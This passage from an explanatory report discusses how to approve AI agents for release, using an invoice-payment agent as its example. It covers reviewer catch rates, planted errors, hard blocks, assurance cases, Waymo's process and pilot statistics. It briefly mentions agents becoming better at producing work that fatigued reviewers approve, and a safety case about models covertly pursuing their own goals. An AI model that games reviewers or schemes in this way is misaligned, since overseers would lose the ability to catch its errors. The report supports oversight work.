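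The model was behaving sensibly on false information. Its instructions put a lookup at 3 minutes and an undetected error at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so a full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong (27 minutes out of 600), and the stated rate was 3%. A warning to treat that rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the model wrote that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. Yet whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error.

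Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct, and had them research its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, participants who first read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but no better overall.

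This is a reason for the invoice company to be careful about what it tells its clerks. Telling them that the agent is 97% accurate would be correct on average across all invoices but misleading about the flagged ones, where the error rate is 7%. For a new supplier with an odd layout, the error rate could be 30%.

### Twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief called in June 2025 for it to double its output using AI. Code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if the extra volume had overwhelmed reviewers.

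This is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions, but it doesn't show that human reviewers kept up as the load on each of them doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked at, or human review may never have prevented many reversals. Some faults may also not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues call reversals a coarse measure that misses defects and incidents, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

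Reviewers seem to scrutinize AI-written code once they engage with it. At this company, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code.

The larger problem may be work that nobody reviews. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated changes in their data from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference among 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points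 lower for AI-written changes than for other changes, and this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. However, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from developers who run fleets of agents. Those developers' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI explains only part of their low rate.

Code is also more forgiving than payments, because a developer can often reverse a faulty change within minutes.

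### Do agents wear their supervisors down?

The studies above mostly measure a single session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that the problem grows over time because supervising an agent erodes the skills that supervision needs. This builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine work, its operators lose practice and are then least prepared for the rare failure that requires them. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve more, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success or train on them, and the agents become better at producing work that tired people approve.

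The paper answers three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better tools might solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that an explanation can itself mislead a reviewer and that no screen design makes up for a shift that is too long. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences depends on judges who are subject to the same fatigue.

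The objection about tools seems the best supported, since the law students did better when they could see the evidence. But they worked for only four hours, which doesn't show how well a clerk checks in the sixth month. On that question, the paper relies heavily on self-reports, interviews and research on other kinds of automation. Its claim about agents is plausible but largely unmeasured. A company can measure its own clerks, so it doesn't have to settle the general argument.

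### Sixty per cent of 210 errors

Suppose the invoice clerks catch 60% of the errors they see. With e for the agent's error rate, f for the share of errors that reach a clerk and d for the share of those that the clerk fixes, the error rate after review is:

e × (1 − f × d) = 3% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) = 1.74%

The clerks fix 126 of the 210 flagged errors and miss 84. With the 90 errors that never reached them, 174 remain each month. The earlier error rate of 0.9% would be right only if the clerks fixed every flagged error. The actual rate is about 1.7%, so the company misses its 99% target.

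Neither checking every invoice nor adding a second and third clerk would bring the remaining errors down to the limit of 100. If clerks checked all 10,000 invoices and still caught 60% of the errors, 120 would remain. A second clerk who independently caught 60% of what the first one missed would reduce the 174 remaining errors to about 124, and a third would reduce them to about 103. Real reviewers would do worse, because clerks tend to miss the same errors.

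Slower review might help. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one and e is about 2.718. If clerks catch 60% in three minutes, κ is about 3.3 minutes. To catch the 95% that the target requires, they would need about ten minutes an invoice, or 500 hours a month for the flagged invoices alone, which is as long as a three-minute check of all 10,000 would take. The formula assumes that a clerk who keeps looking will eventually find any error, which is too optimistic for a clerk who does not know what a forged letterhead looks like.

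Clerks can also introduce errors. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 2,790 correctly matched invoices in the flagged group, they would add about 28 errors a month.

Improving the agent may therefore be cheaper. With the same clerks and the same flagging, the company would meet its target if the agent's own error rate fell from 3% to about 1.7%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-assistance programme, suggests that the AI's detection of errors and reviewers' correction of them can matter equally. With AI-guided review alone, 21 jurisdictions reached their error target if reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, and 17 did if reviewers corrected 60%. The numbers were the same when the AI's ability to detect errors was varied between 100% and 60% instead.

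### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The 60% is invented, like the 100% before it. A company can measure its own rate by planting known errors among the cases its reviewers handle and counting how many they fix. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these planted errors canaries and recommends that a reviewer who misses one take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Before any money moves, the software must withdraw every planted error that a reviewer misses.

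*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) illustrates how to test reviewers with planted errors, though its reviewers were AI systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several systems. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all made by deleting something from a paper. He did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything.

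The company should therefore plant several types of error, including omissions such as a credit note the agent failed to deduct, and report the catch rate for each. It should also count the correct invoices that clerks change. If it wants to use an AI model as a second checker, it should test the model on omissions in particular. The physicians in the planted-error study caught omissions about as often as other errors, but Fox and colleagues found that AI judges were close to guessing when they had to tell a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. The AI judges did better when they first listed the facts the note should contain and then looked for each one.

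Planted errors can make reviewers seem more accurate than they are if the errors are easier to spot than natural ones. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures that duplicated another company's figure in the same brief, and 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The company can reduce this problem by copying real mistakes from the agent's earlier tests.

If the company adds 200 invoices with planted errors to a month's flagged invoices, the share of wrong ones rises from 7% to about 13%, and the clerks may become more alert than usual. Adding twenty a month would hardly change the share, but collecting 120 would take six months. If clerks caught 72 of those 120, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 51% to 68%. For a decision before release, the company could test clerks on a realistic queue built from old invoices. They will probably know that this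 is a test, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on their usual catch rate.

Measuring staff this way is also surveillance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that managers may reuse the data to judge performance and that staff may start to work to score well. It seems fairer and more informative to tell clerks that the company plants errors, and to use the results to change the workload or the screen rather than anyone's pay.

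### Oversight as a release criterion

A catch rate shows whether review works but not why it fails. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for an effective overseer, proposed by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. The company can turn these into tests:

| What the clerk needs | How the company tests it |
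|---|---|
| Authority | In a drill, a clerk stops a payment without asking a manager, and it stays stopped |
| Evidence | The screen shows the invoice, order and supplier record together, with the lines the agent relied on highlighted |
| Skill | Each clerk regularly matches a batch of invoices by hand and gets them right |
| Time | The catch rate holds at the planned pace, late in a shift and at the end of the month |
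| Motivation | Nobody's bonus depends on approvals per hour, and nobody reviews an agent they built |

For payments to new bank accounts, the company might also make clerks record the account number from the supplier file before they see the agent's answer. This keeps the answer from swaying them, but it takes longer, and people tend to dislike systems that make them think first.

The release criterion should be a number, because clerks could meet "a trained clerk reviews every flagged invoice" without catching any errors. The 99% target allows clerks to miss 10 of the 210 flagged errors, or 4.8%. If they fixed all of 62 planted errors, the company could be 95% confident that their true miss rate was below 4.8%. With 200 planted errors, they could miss four and the company could still have that confidence. A criterion might read: "At the planned pace, clerks fix at least 196 of 200 planted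 errors, and the matches they spoil do not push the expected monthly total of errors above 100." Forged invoices and changed bank details need a separate count.

Clerks who catch 60% of the errors would fall far short of this criterion. The company could then keep the agent on read-only work, improve it and test again, or openly accept a target of about 98%.

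## How is a release decision justified and recorded?

The invoice company now has an error rate for its agent, a catch rate for its clerks, and results from forged invoices and permission tests. Some of these results will be good and others bad, so the company needs a rule for combining them into one release decision. It should set that rule, like the criteria, before it has the results.

### Averages, minimum scores and hard blocks

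Suppose an agent scores 95 out of 100 for its behaviour in tests, 90 for the quality of its instructions and tools, 85 for legal compliance, and 20 for governance because nobody has decided who may stop it. The ordinary average is 72.5, which looks respectable. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is harsher on the low score:

(95 × 90 × 85 × 20)^(1/4) ≈ 62

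*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) bases the ProofAgent Index on a geometric mean of these four dimensions. Bousetouane works for the company that develops the index. In the paper's experiments, an agent needed a score of 65 to count as "ready with caveats" and 85 to count as "ready".

The agent above falls just short of the 65 needed to pass, but the geometric mean would not reliably block agents with similarly weak governance. If the agent's governance score rose from 20 to 25, its overall score would reach 65.3 and it would pass, perhaps still with nobody authorized to stop it. An agent that scored 99 on the other three dimensions would pass even with a governance score of 20.

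The index therefore adds hard blocks, which cap the final score at 64 regardless of the other results. Triggers include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of the rules on tools, and a model too weak for the risks of its use. Missing evidence on a required dimension also blocks release, so a company cannot improve its score by leaving out a test it might do badly on.

A minimum score for each dimension is a simpler remedy. Researchers at Princeton recommend minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before production. A minimum of 60 would stop the agent that scored 20 for governance. But each dimension's score is usually an average too, so an agent could pass nine out of ten governance checks and score 90 even if the failed check was for a working stop button. Of these rules, only a hard block on that check would reliably stop the release.

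The invoice company might refuse release if the agent manages to edit a supplier's bank details, if it pays a forged invoice in the test, or if no clerk has the authority to stop the agent. The company should probably keep this list of hard blocks short, because managers would soon look for ways around it if a missed discount could block a release.

### What the index's validation can show

Bousetouane tested the index on 12 agent configurations, which combined two fields (healthcare and finance), three AI models, and either weak or fuller instructions and safeguards. Bousetouane calculated the index for each configuration from 25 turns of conversation containing traps, and used another ten turns with different traps to determine whether the configuration passed or failed. Eight failed and four passed.

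The reported AUC is 0.98. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failing configuration has a lower index than a randomly chosen passing one, counting a tie as half. The 12 configurations give 32 such pairs. The failing configuration had the lower index in 31 of them, and the other pair tied.

Bousetouane's table of scores contradicts the paper's reported AUC of 0.80 for the behaviour score alone, which the paper treats as evidence that capability is not the same as readiness. All eight failing configurations had behaviour scores of about 52 or lower, and all four passing ones had 96 or higher, so the behaviour score alone separated them perfectly. The hard-block cap of 64 changed none of the scores, because every blocked configuration already scored below 57, yet the paper credits the cap with raising the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98. The case for hard blocks therefore rests on the arithmetic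 above rather than on this experiment.

The middle band, "ready with caveats", also looks unreliable. Two of the three configurations in it failed the second set of traps, and no hard block had applied to either.

Even a flawless result on 12 configurations would be weak evidence about real use, because the same software supplied both sets of traps, AI models did the scoring, and the study included no real customers or losses. A larger run of 10,000 turns is more informative about configurations. With the fuller instructions and safeguards, the mid-sized model's defect rate on the traps fell from 49.79% to 0.54%. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear which of them helped, but the size of the drop is a strong reason to approve a complete configuration rather than a model.

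### An assurance case for the invoice agent

An assurance case gives the reasons for believing that the agent is safe enough, which a score does not provide. When it concerns safety, people usually call it a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The main claim depends on smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The case should also list its assumptions, because if one is false, the agent can pass every test and still cause a loss.

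Suppose the company has improved its agent, which now makes 15 ordinary errors on 1,000 fresh invoices, a rate of 1.5% with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. Clerks still check the 3,000 least certain invoices, which contain 70% of the errors, and fix 60% of the errors they see. This leaves 87 errors a month, or 116 if the clerks also spoil 1% of the good matches they check. If the agent's error rate is really 2.5% and the clerks fix only 51% of the errors they see, which is the lower end of the interval for their catch rate, the total including spoiled matches is about 190.

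The company still cannot claim 99%, so it lowers its target to 98%, which allows 200 errors a month. Because it is loosening a criterion after a failure, it has to record the old target, the reason for the change and who agreed to it.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper mainly about robots, recommends that the main claim name the versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions, authority and acceptable risk. For the invoice agent, it could read: "Version 2.3 may match and pay invoices in euros from existing suppliers, while clerks check the 3,000 least certain each month. At most 200 ordinary errors a month will remain, and misdirected payments will be no more likely than with manual matching." The supporting claims might be:

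| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200 ordinary errors a month remain | 15 errors in 1,000 invoices; clerks fixed 72 of 120 planted errors | The least certain invoices still hold about 70% of the errors |
| The agent cannot pay an account outside the supplier file | The payment system refused every attempt made with the agent's credentials | **Weakest assumption: the bank details in the supplier file are correct** |
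| A clerk can cancel a bad payment before it leaves | In drills, clerks stopped payments during the end-of-day hold | Somebody reads the payment list every working day |

The assumption about the supplier file is the weakest because nothing in the evidence column tests it. A fraudster could phone the accounts department posing as a supplier and persuade a clerk to change the bank details. The agent would then match a genuine invoice correctly and pay the fraudster. A clerk matching invoices by hand might have noticed the new account.

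The company could require clerks to call the supplier on a number already on file before changing its details, and then test the clerks with fake requests. Otherwise, it could block the agent from paying any supplier whose details have changed recently.

The 70% figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 15 errors. If the confidence score stopped predicting errors at all, the less favourable estimate would rise from 190 to about 240 and exceed the limit. However, random checks should reveal this within months, and these errors cost little, whereas one wrong entry in the supplier file could cost 20,000 euros before anybody noticed.

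*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns against pooling evidence without asking whether it could all fail for the same reason. The 1.5% and the 70% come from the same 1,000 invoices and labels. If the people who labelled the invoices overlooked one kind of error, both numbers could be too optimistic.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published an unusually detailed account of its release decisions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company reviews before it deploys a new version. Several cover the driving, including predicted collision rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, obedience to traffic rules, and stops that block other vehicles. Others cover the company's own work, including whether engineers have finished the hazard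 analysis, dealt with security weaknesses and prepared to monitor the cars on the road.

Each assessment method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board then approves or rejects the release and is accountable for the result. The board approves the targets before each evaluation begins, so the engineers cannot set their own targets after seeing the results.

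An approval also sets the terms of the release. The board can exclude conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the mileage among cities, and introduce the version gradually. The invoice company could similarly cap the agent's total payments each month, or give it fewer invoices from a newly acquired subsidiary with less tidy records.

Waymo's board weighs all the release criteria together, and none has formal priority. It does not combine the results into one number because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet calculate a single total risk from such different sources. They add that a single event has blocked an entire deployment. This approach relies heavily on the judgement of people who have years of driving data and a specialist for every method. An accounts department has neither, so it would probably do better with a few written conditions, any one of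 which would block a release.

The paper does not give Waymo's numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the board is or how often it approves a version that misses one. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a shorter account for the public, acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to build the case for readiness. Both documents are Waymo's own descriptions of its intended process. They are a good model for organising a release decision, but weak evidence that the process makes the cars safer.

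### Compared with what?

Several of Waymo's criteria compare the car with human drivers. One internal benchmark models a driver who is sober and watching the road when a conflict begins, a higher standard than the average driver meets. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that the UN and EU rules it examines also use human driving as a baseline, but notes that it remains unclear how companies should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

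The invoice company can measure its baseline by rechecking a sample of invoices that clerks matched without the agent. Suppose the clerks alone leave 150 ordinary errors a month. With the agent, the best estimate is 116 and the less favourable one is about 190, so the agent is probably an improvement, but the company cannot be sure. Comparing totals also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Clerks' mistakes tend to be scattered, whereas an agent that misreads one supplier's layout might get all 50 of that supplier's invoices wrong.

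A human baseline can also be far too low. In the Los Angeles court described earlier, 4% of the audited judgments had defects that should have prevented them. A new system that was wrong in 3% of cases would do better than the court and still harm people who did not owe the money. An absolute limit on errors avoids this problem, but a limit of zero would make the court reject the new system and keep a process that makes more mistakes.

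The company could also weigh benefit against harm. If manual matching takes six minutes an invoice, the clerks spend 1,000 hours a month on it. With the agent, they spend 150 hours on flagged invoices. At 40 euros an hour, this saves about 34,000 euros a month before the cost of the agent. On the less favourable estimate, the agent adds 40 ordinary errors, which cost 1,600 euros. The agent passes this test, but it would still pass if it also sent 20,000 euros to a fraudster every month, which is a good reason not to rely on this test alone.

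The cost calculation is also harder to defend when the company keeps the savings but someone else is harmed, such as a person wrongly refused a loan. It seems best to set an absolute limit on serious errors, compare ordinary errors with current human performance, and use the cost calculation only to decide whether the project is worth doing.

### Who signs

The person who signs should have the authority to refuse and be accountable for the losses if the agent fails. At the invoice company, that is probably the finance director. The engineers who built the agent should supply evidence but not approve the release, because after months of work they may be biased toward believing it works. Before the director signs, someone else who understands the tests should review them and be able to take an objection to the director's superiors. US bank regulators ask for this kind of review, which they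 call "effective challenge".

Waymo separates these roles even within its safety work. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the assessment methods write its safety case. The owners of the methods then check the descriptions for accuracy, and another independent reviewer looks for bias. A small company could ask its outside accountant, or a manager from a department that gains nothing from the launch, to do the independent review.

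Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose reviews by people from outside the team, using interviews, documents and a common grading scale. They tried the method on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had built partly because of what its leader called the business's "aggressiveness" to show that it was doing something in AI. The firm had not properly consulted the intended users, and it never deployed the tool. A sceptical reviewer at the start could have saved the firm most of that work.

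However, the researchers examined this system after the firm had withdrawn it, so they did not show that a review would have changed anything. One expert they interviewed could not imagine any past employer submitting to an outside review. The accounting firm PwC, which could profit from selling such reviews, sponsors the centre that funded the research.

An independent signer can approve a document without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is becoming more likely. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. Now people work under more time pressure, and an AI model can produce a coherent case that nobody involved understands.

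Barrett and colleagues propose assessing the signer as well as the system. The signer states why their understanding is sufficient, lists what they do not understand, and explains whether it matters. They should also be able to explain the case, reason from it, predict what the system would do, challenge the argument and revise their view. A reviewer could ask the finance director what happens to unpaid invoices if the bank-check service fails on the last day of the month, or which test result would have changed their decision. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for an invented robotics company but have not tried them on anybody, so the tests' value is unproven, though a conversation like this would take only about ten minutes.

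### Releases that nobody signs

Some organisations release at least some changes on the basis of automated test results alone, without human review. In VentureBeat's July 2026 survey, as reported by Plumb, 75% of organisations with autonomous agents did this or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy such agents. Of those, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk cases, 24% were building towards it, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

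A change in the mix of respondents explains at most part of the fall. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but among those respondents the share fell even further, from 88% to 61%. Still, the two surveys drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Even with a random sample of 118, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points.

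VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (23 July 2026) covers a survey of 157 enterprises. Two-thirds of them allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards allowing them. That share appears to include organisations without autonomous agents, so it is not directly comparable with the 75%.

Respondents have reason to be cautious, since about half of the 157 enterprises had released an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment reported at least one such failure of an agent or AI feature in the previous year. It is unclear whether human approval would have helped, because the articles do not separate releases that a person approved from those that nobody did.

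The invoice company could rely on test results alone to approve a change to the wording of a mismatch report, because such a change is easy to reverse, but it should require more than test results before giving the system new authority to make payments.

### Criteria the agent does not meet

Few systems meet every criterion, but the company has options between full release and none. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, lists the possible decisions as approve, restrict, remediate, reject or continue monitoring. Restriction is often the best response to a failed test. An agent that paid a forged invoice in a test must not make payments, but it might still prepare them for a clerk to approve, if the clerks' own tests support that.

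An exception is different because the company gives the agent a power even though a relevant criterion is unmet. This can be reasonable for a small problem. Suppose the agent should warn a manager when payments have waited a day for approval, but the warning fails at weekends. The finance director could accept this for 30 days if a clerk checks the queue every Saturday. The record would give the director's name, the reason, the Saturday check, who must fix the warning, and when the exception ends.

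If nobody has repaired the warning by that date, the software should automatically return the agent to read-only work. Otherwise, the 30-day exception could easily become permanent, which is also a risk with the exception for urgent needs in US bank guidance, because it has no end date. If the director wants another 30 days, it seems sensible to require a more senior person's approval, because the director now has an interest in showing that the first exception was harmless.

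Waymo has a comparable procedure for risks that remain above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce them. The company declares each one an "Escalated Issue", which somebody must review and approve, and tracks whether staff resolve it within a set time. The next release review takes into account the number of open issues and missed deadlines. Counting them is useful because minor exceptions can add up to a serious risk even if each looked acceptable alone.

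Nobody should be able to grant an exception to a hard block. If the company decides that a block was a mistake, it should change the criterion openly, with the same people who set it, and test again.

### The release record

The release record brings the decision together in a document short enough for a clerk or auditor to read. It can link to the full assurance case and test results. For the invoice agent, it might contain:

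| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match and pay invoices in euros from existing suppliers |
| Forbidden uses | Edit bank details, add suppliers, negotiate payment terms |
| Versions | Agent 2.3, with the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools, and a list of permissions |
| Test report | 15 ordinary errors in 1,000 invoices; none of 200 forged invoices paid; all forbidden actions refused; clerks fixed 72 of 120 planted errors |
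| Oversight procedure | Clerks check the 3,000 least certain invoices and 200 others each month, approve payments to changed accounts, and read the payment list before the daily release |
| Residual risks | Up to about 190 ordinary errors a month; fraudulent bank details in the supplier file. Accepted by the finance director, by name |
| Changed criteria and exceptions | Target lowered from 99% to 98%; weekend warning not working, accepted until 3 March 2027 |
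| Stop conditions | Any payment to the wrong party; five or more errors among the month's 200 random checks; no clerk available to read the payment list |
| Owner | The head of accounts, by name, with a deputy |
| Expiry date | 31 July 2027 |

Recording the forbidden uses matters because people tend to find new work for a system that performs well. If a manager later asks the agent to negotiate with suppliers, the record shows that nobody has tested or approved that use.

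A stop condition should specify a number or an event that a clerk can recognise without calling a meeting. If the estimates are right, the 200 random checks should find one or two errors in a typical month. Chance alone would produce five or more in only about one month in a hundred, so five is a reasonable threshold for stopping to investigate.

The expiry date puts the burden of justifying the release on the people who want to continue it. The software withdraws the agent's power to pay on 31 July unless the finance director signs again, so nobody has to find the time and evidence to object first. The company should choose a date outside its busiest period, or the director may renew the release just to keep payments moving.

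Staff also leave, and any reasons they haven't recorded are lost. The teams behind both systems that Kim and colleagues examined had changed members, and three successive teams had worked on the public agency's housing tool. Someone who joins the accounts department in June should be able to learn from the record why clerks check 3,000 invoices rather than 1,000.

### What suppliers do not tell deployers

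The record will probably have gaps because the company bought its AI model from an outside provider. The company may not know what data the provider trained the model on, which safety tests the model failed before release, or what the provider will change next month. Barrett and colleagues point out that a deployer could build its own argument much more easily if the provider supplied a safety case for the model as a component, as makers of industrial parts might do. They found that developers of the most advanced models do not currently offer customers such safety cases.

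The robotics example uses a safety case that Google DeepMind published about scheming, the risk that a model covertly pursues goals of its own. Even a good safety case of this kind would cover only one risk, and it would need the deployer's own evidence about what the model can access and who monitors it.

The company should record what it does not know as "unknown" and then decide whether the gap matters. It can test how often the agent misreads an invoice without seeing the training data. It cannot easily test whether the provider will replace the model without notice, so it should ask for notice in the contract and have its software check the model version. If the provider refuses to answer a question that bears on a hard block, the company should not give the agent the power in question. Kim and colleagues use a separate grade for this situation, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation",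 so that a reviewer does not have to guess.

### Do these records become paperwork?

Critics can fairly object that a busy company will fill in the fields, file the document and carry on as before. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations may use assurance for "performative compliance", and Barrett and colleagues describe documents that no longer reflect anybody's understanding. An AI model could produce the table above, with plausible numbers, in a few seconds. A polished record could then be worse than none, because it would make the finance director feel safer without good reason.

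The best protection is to connect the record to controls that work even if nobody reads it. Sure similarly distinguishes evidence from control, because a log can prove what an agent did but does not stop an improper payment. The record's list of forbidden uses and its expiry date have an effect if the payment system blocks those uses and withdraws the agent's access on that date. A field that affects neither the software nor anybody's behaviour is a good candidate for deletion.

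Writing the case can also change the system, if people do it early enough. Barrett and colleagues report that the analysis changed the design of their invented company's coding agent and its safeguards. For example, they had claimed that the company could shut the agent down if it misbehaved, but then had to account for code the agent had already written for robots in customers' hands. It would be useful to consider the same problem for the invoice agent, since stopping it does not recover payments it has already made. Because the researchers were applying their own method, the exercise shows that the approach can produce useful questions, but not that a typical company would ask them.

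A company can check whether its release records have become a formality by counting how often reviews led to a refusal, restriction or delay in the past year. If none did, either every system deserved approval as proposed or the reviews have no effect. The company can also give a clerk the record and ask when and how they should stop the agent. If the clerk can't answer, the company should rewrite the record before it renews the release.

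## What can a pilot show about safety later on?

Suppose the finance director approves only a pilot, in which the agent pays 500 invoices a month from twenty long-standing suppliers. After two months, none of its 1,000 payments has gone to the wrong party, and the clerks are pleased. The director must then decide whether the agent may handle all 10,000 invoices a month. The pilot is good evidence about things that happen often, but it is weaker evidence about rare events such as misdirected payments.

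### What live use reveals

A pilot is a good way to find faults in how a system works with its surroundings. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, found several when it introduced AI Consult, an assistant that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda's staff tested the tool extensively before launch. The staff discovered only when they sat beside clinicians at work that its warnings often came too late, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

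Live use also showed how clinicians behaved and how long their visits took. Some wrote up their visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so a warning about the prescription was of little use. The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it.

The invoice pilot would reveal similar problems, along with the agent's common errors. In 1,000 invoices, an error that affects one invoice in 100 will almost certainly appear, but one that affects one in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance.

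### No serious errors in 1,000 invoices

If p is the true rate of serious errors, the chance that n independent invoices all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants to know how high p could be before a clean pilot would be a surprising piece of luck, with a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

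p ≈ 3/n

If the system processes 1,000 invoices in the pilot without a serious error, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. In full use, at 10,000 invoices a month, a 0.3% rate would mean 30 misdirected payments a month. The true number is probably much lower, but the pilot alone cannot rule out 30.

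A clean pilot also does little to separate a bad agent from a good one. An agent that would misdirect three payments a month in full use has about a 74% chance of processing 1,000 invoices without misdirecting any, while an agent that would misdirect one payment in three years has a 99.7% chance.

To show that the rate of serious errors is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 invoices without one, which would take five years at the pilot's pace. If one serious error occurs, it needs about 47,000 invoices in total. To show that serious errors happen less than once in three years, it would need about nine years of full use without one.

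These figures also assume that somebody notices every serious error. If the company's checks would reveal only 60% of them, a clean pilot of 1,000 invoices is consistent with a serious error rate as high as 0.5%, or 50 errors a month. The company often discovers a misdirected payment only when the supplier asks where its money is, which could be weeks later, so it should wait a month or two after the last payment before calling the pilot clean.

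### Twenty suppliers

The rule of three assumes that the invoices are independent, and invoices from the same supplier are not. They share a layout, a bank and a line in the supplier file, so they tend to go right or wrong together. A standard approximation reduces the number of cases to allow for this:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of invoices per supplier, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A correlation of 0 means that two invoices from one supplier are no more likely to have the same outcome than any other two, and 1 means that they always do. The divisor is called the design effect. With 50 invoices from each of 20 suppliers and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 invoices then count as about 170 independent ones, and the upper limit on the rate of serious errors rises from 0.3% to about 1.8%, or 180 serious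 errors a month in full use.

The correlation of 0.1 is invented, and the company would have to guess it too, because a pilot without serious errors gives no information about how such errors cluster. The formula is still useful for planning. At this correlation, invoices from the same twenty suppliers can never count as more than 200 independent cases, so adding more would barely help. If the company instead took two invoices from each of 500 suppliers, its 1,000 invoices would count as about 910 independent cases and the limit would be 0.33%.

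### How long a clean record would have to be

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Fixing faults along the way did not make the method practical. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that removing the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

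Butler and Finelli's analysis makes an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. An invoice agent is one such system. The company could replay 30,000 old invoices in days and have software compare the bank account the agent chose with the one the supplier confirmed. Butler and Finelli caution that checking the answers often takes longer than producing them. A replay also leaves out the clerks and any new kinds of fraud, but it can test far more invoices than a pilot can.

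*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system, and then sees it run for a period without failures, should expect a 50% chance that it will run for at least as long again before it fails. For the invoice agent, 1,000 invoices without a failure would give a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one, which at full volume takes about two working days. The chance of getting through the first month's 10,000 invoices without a failure would be 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or 9%.

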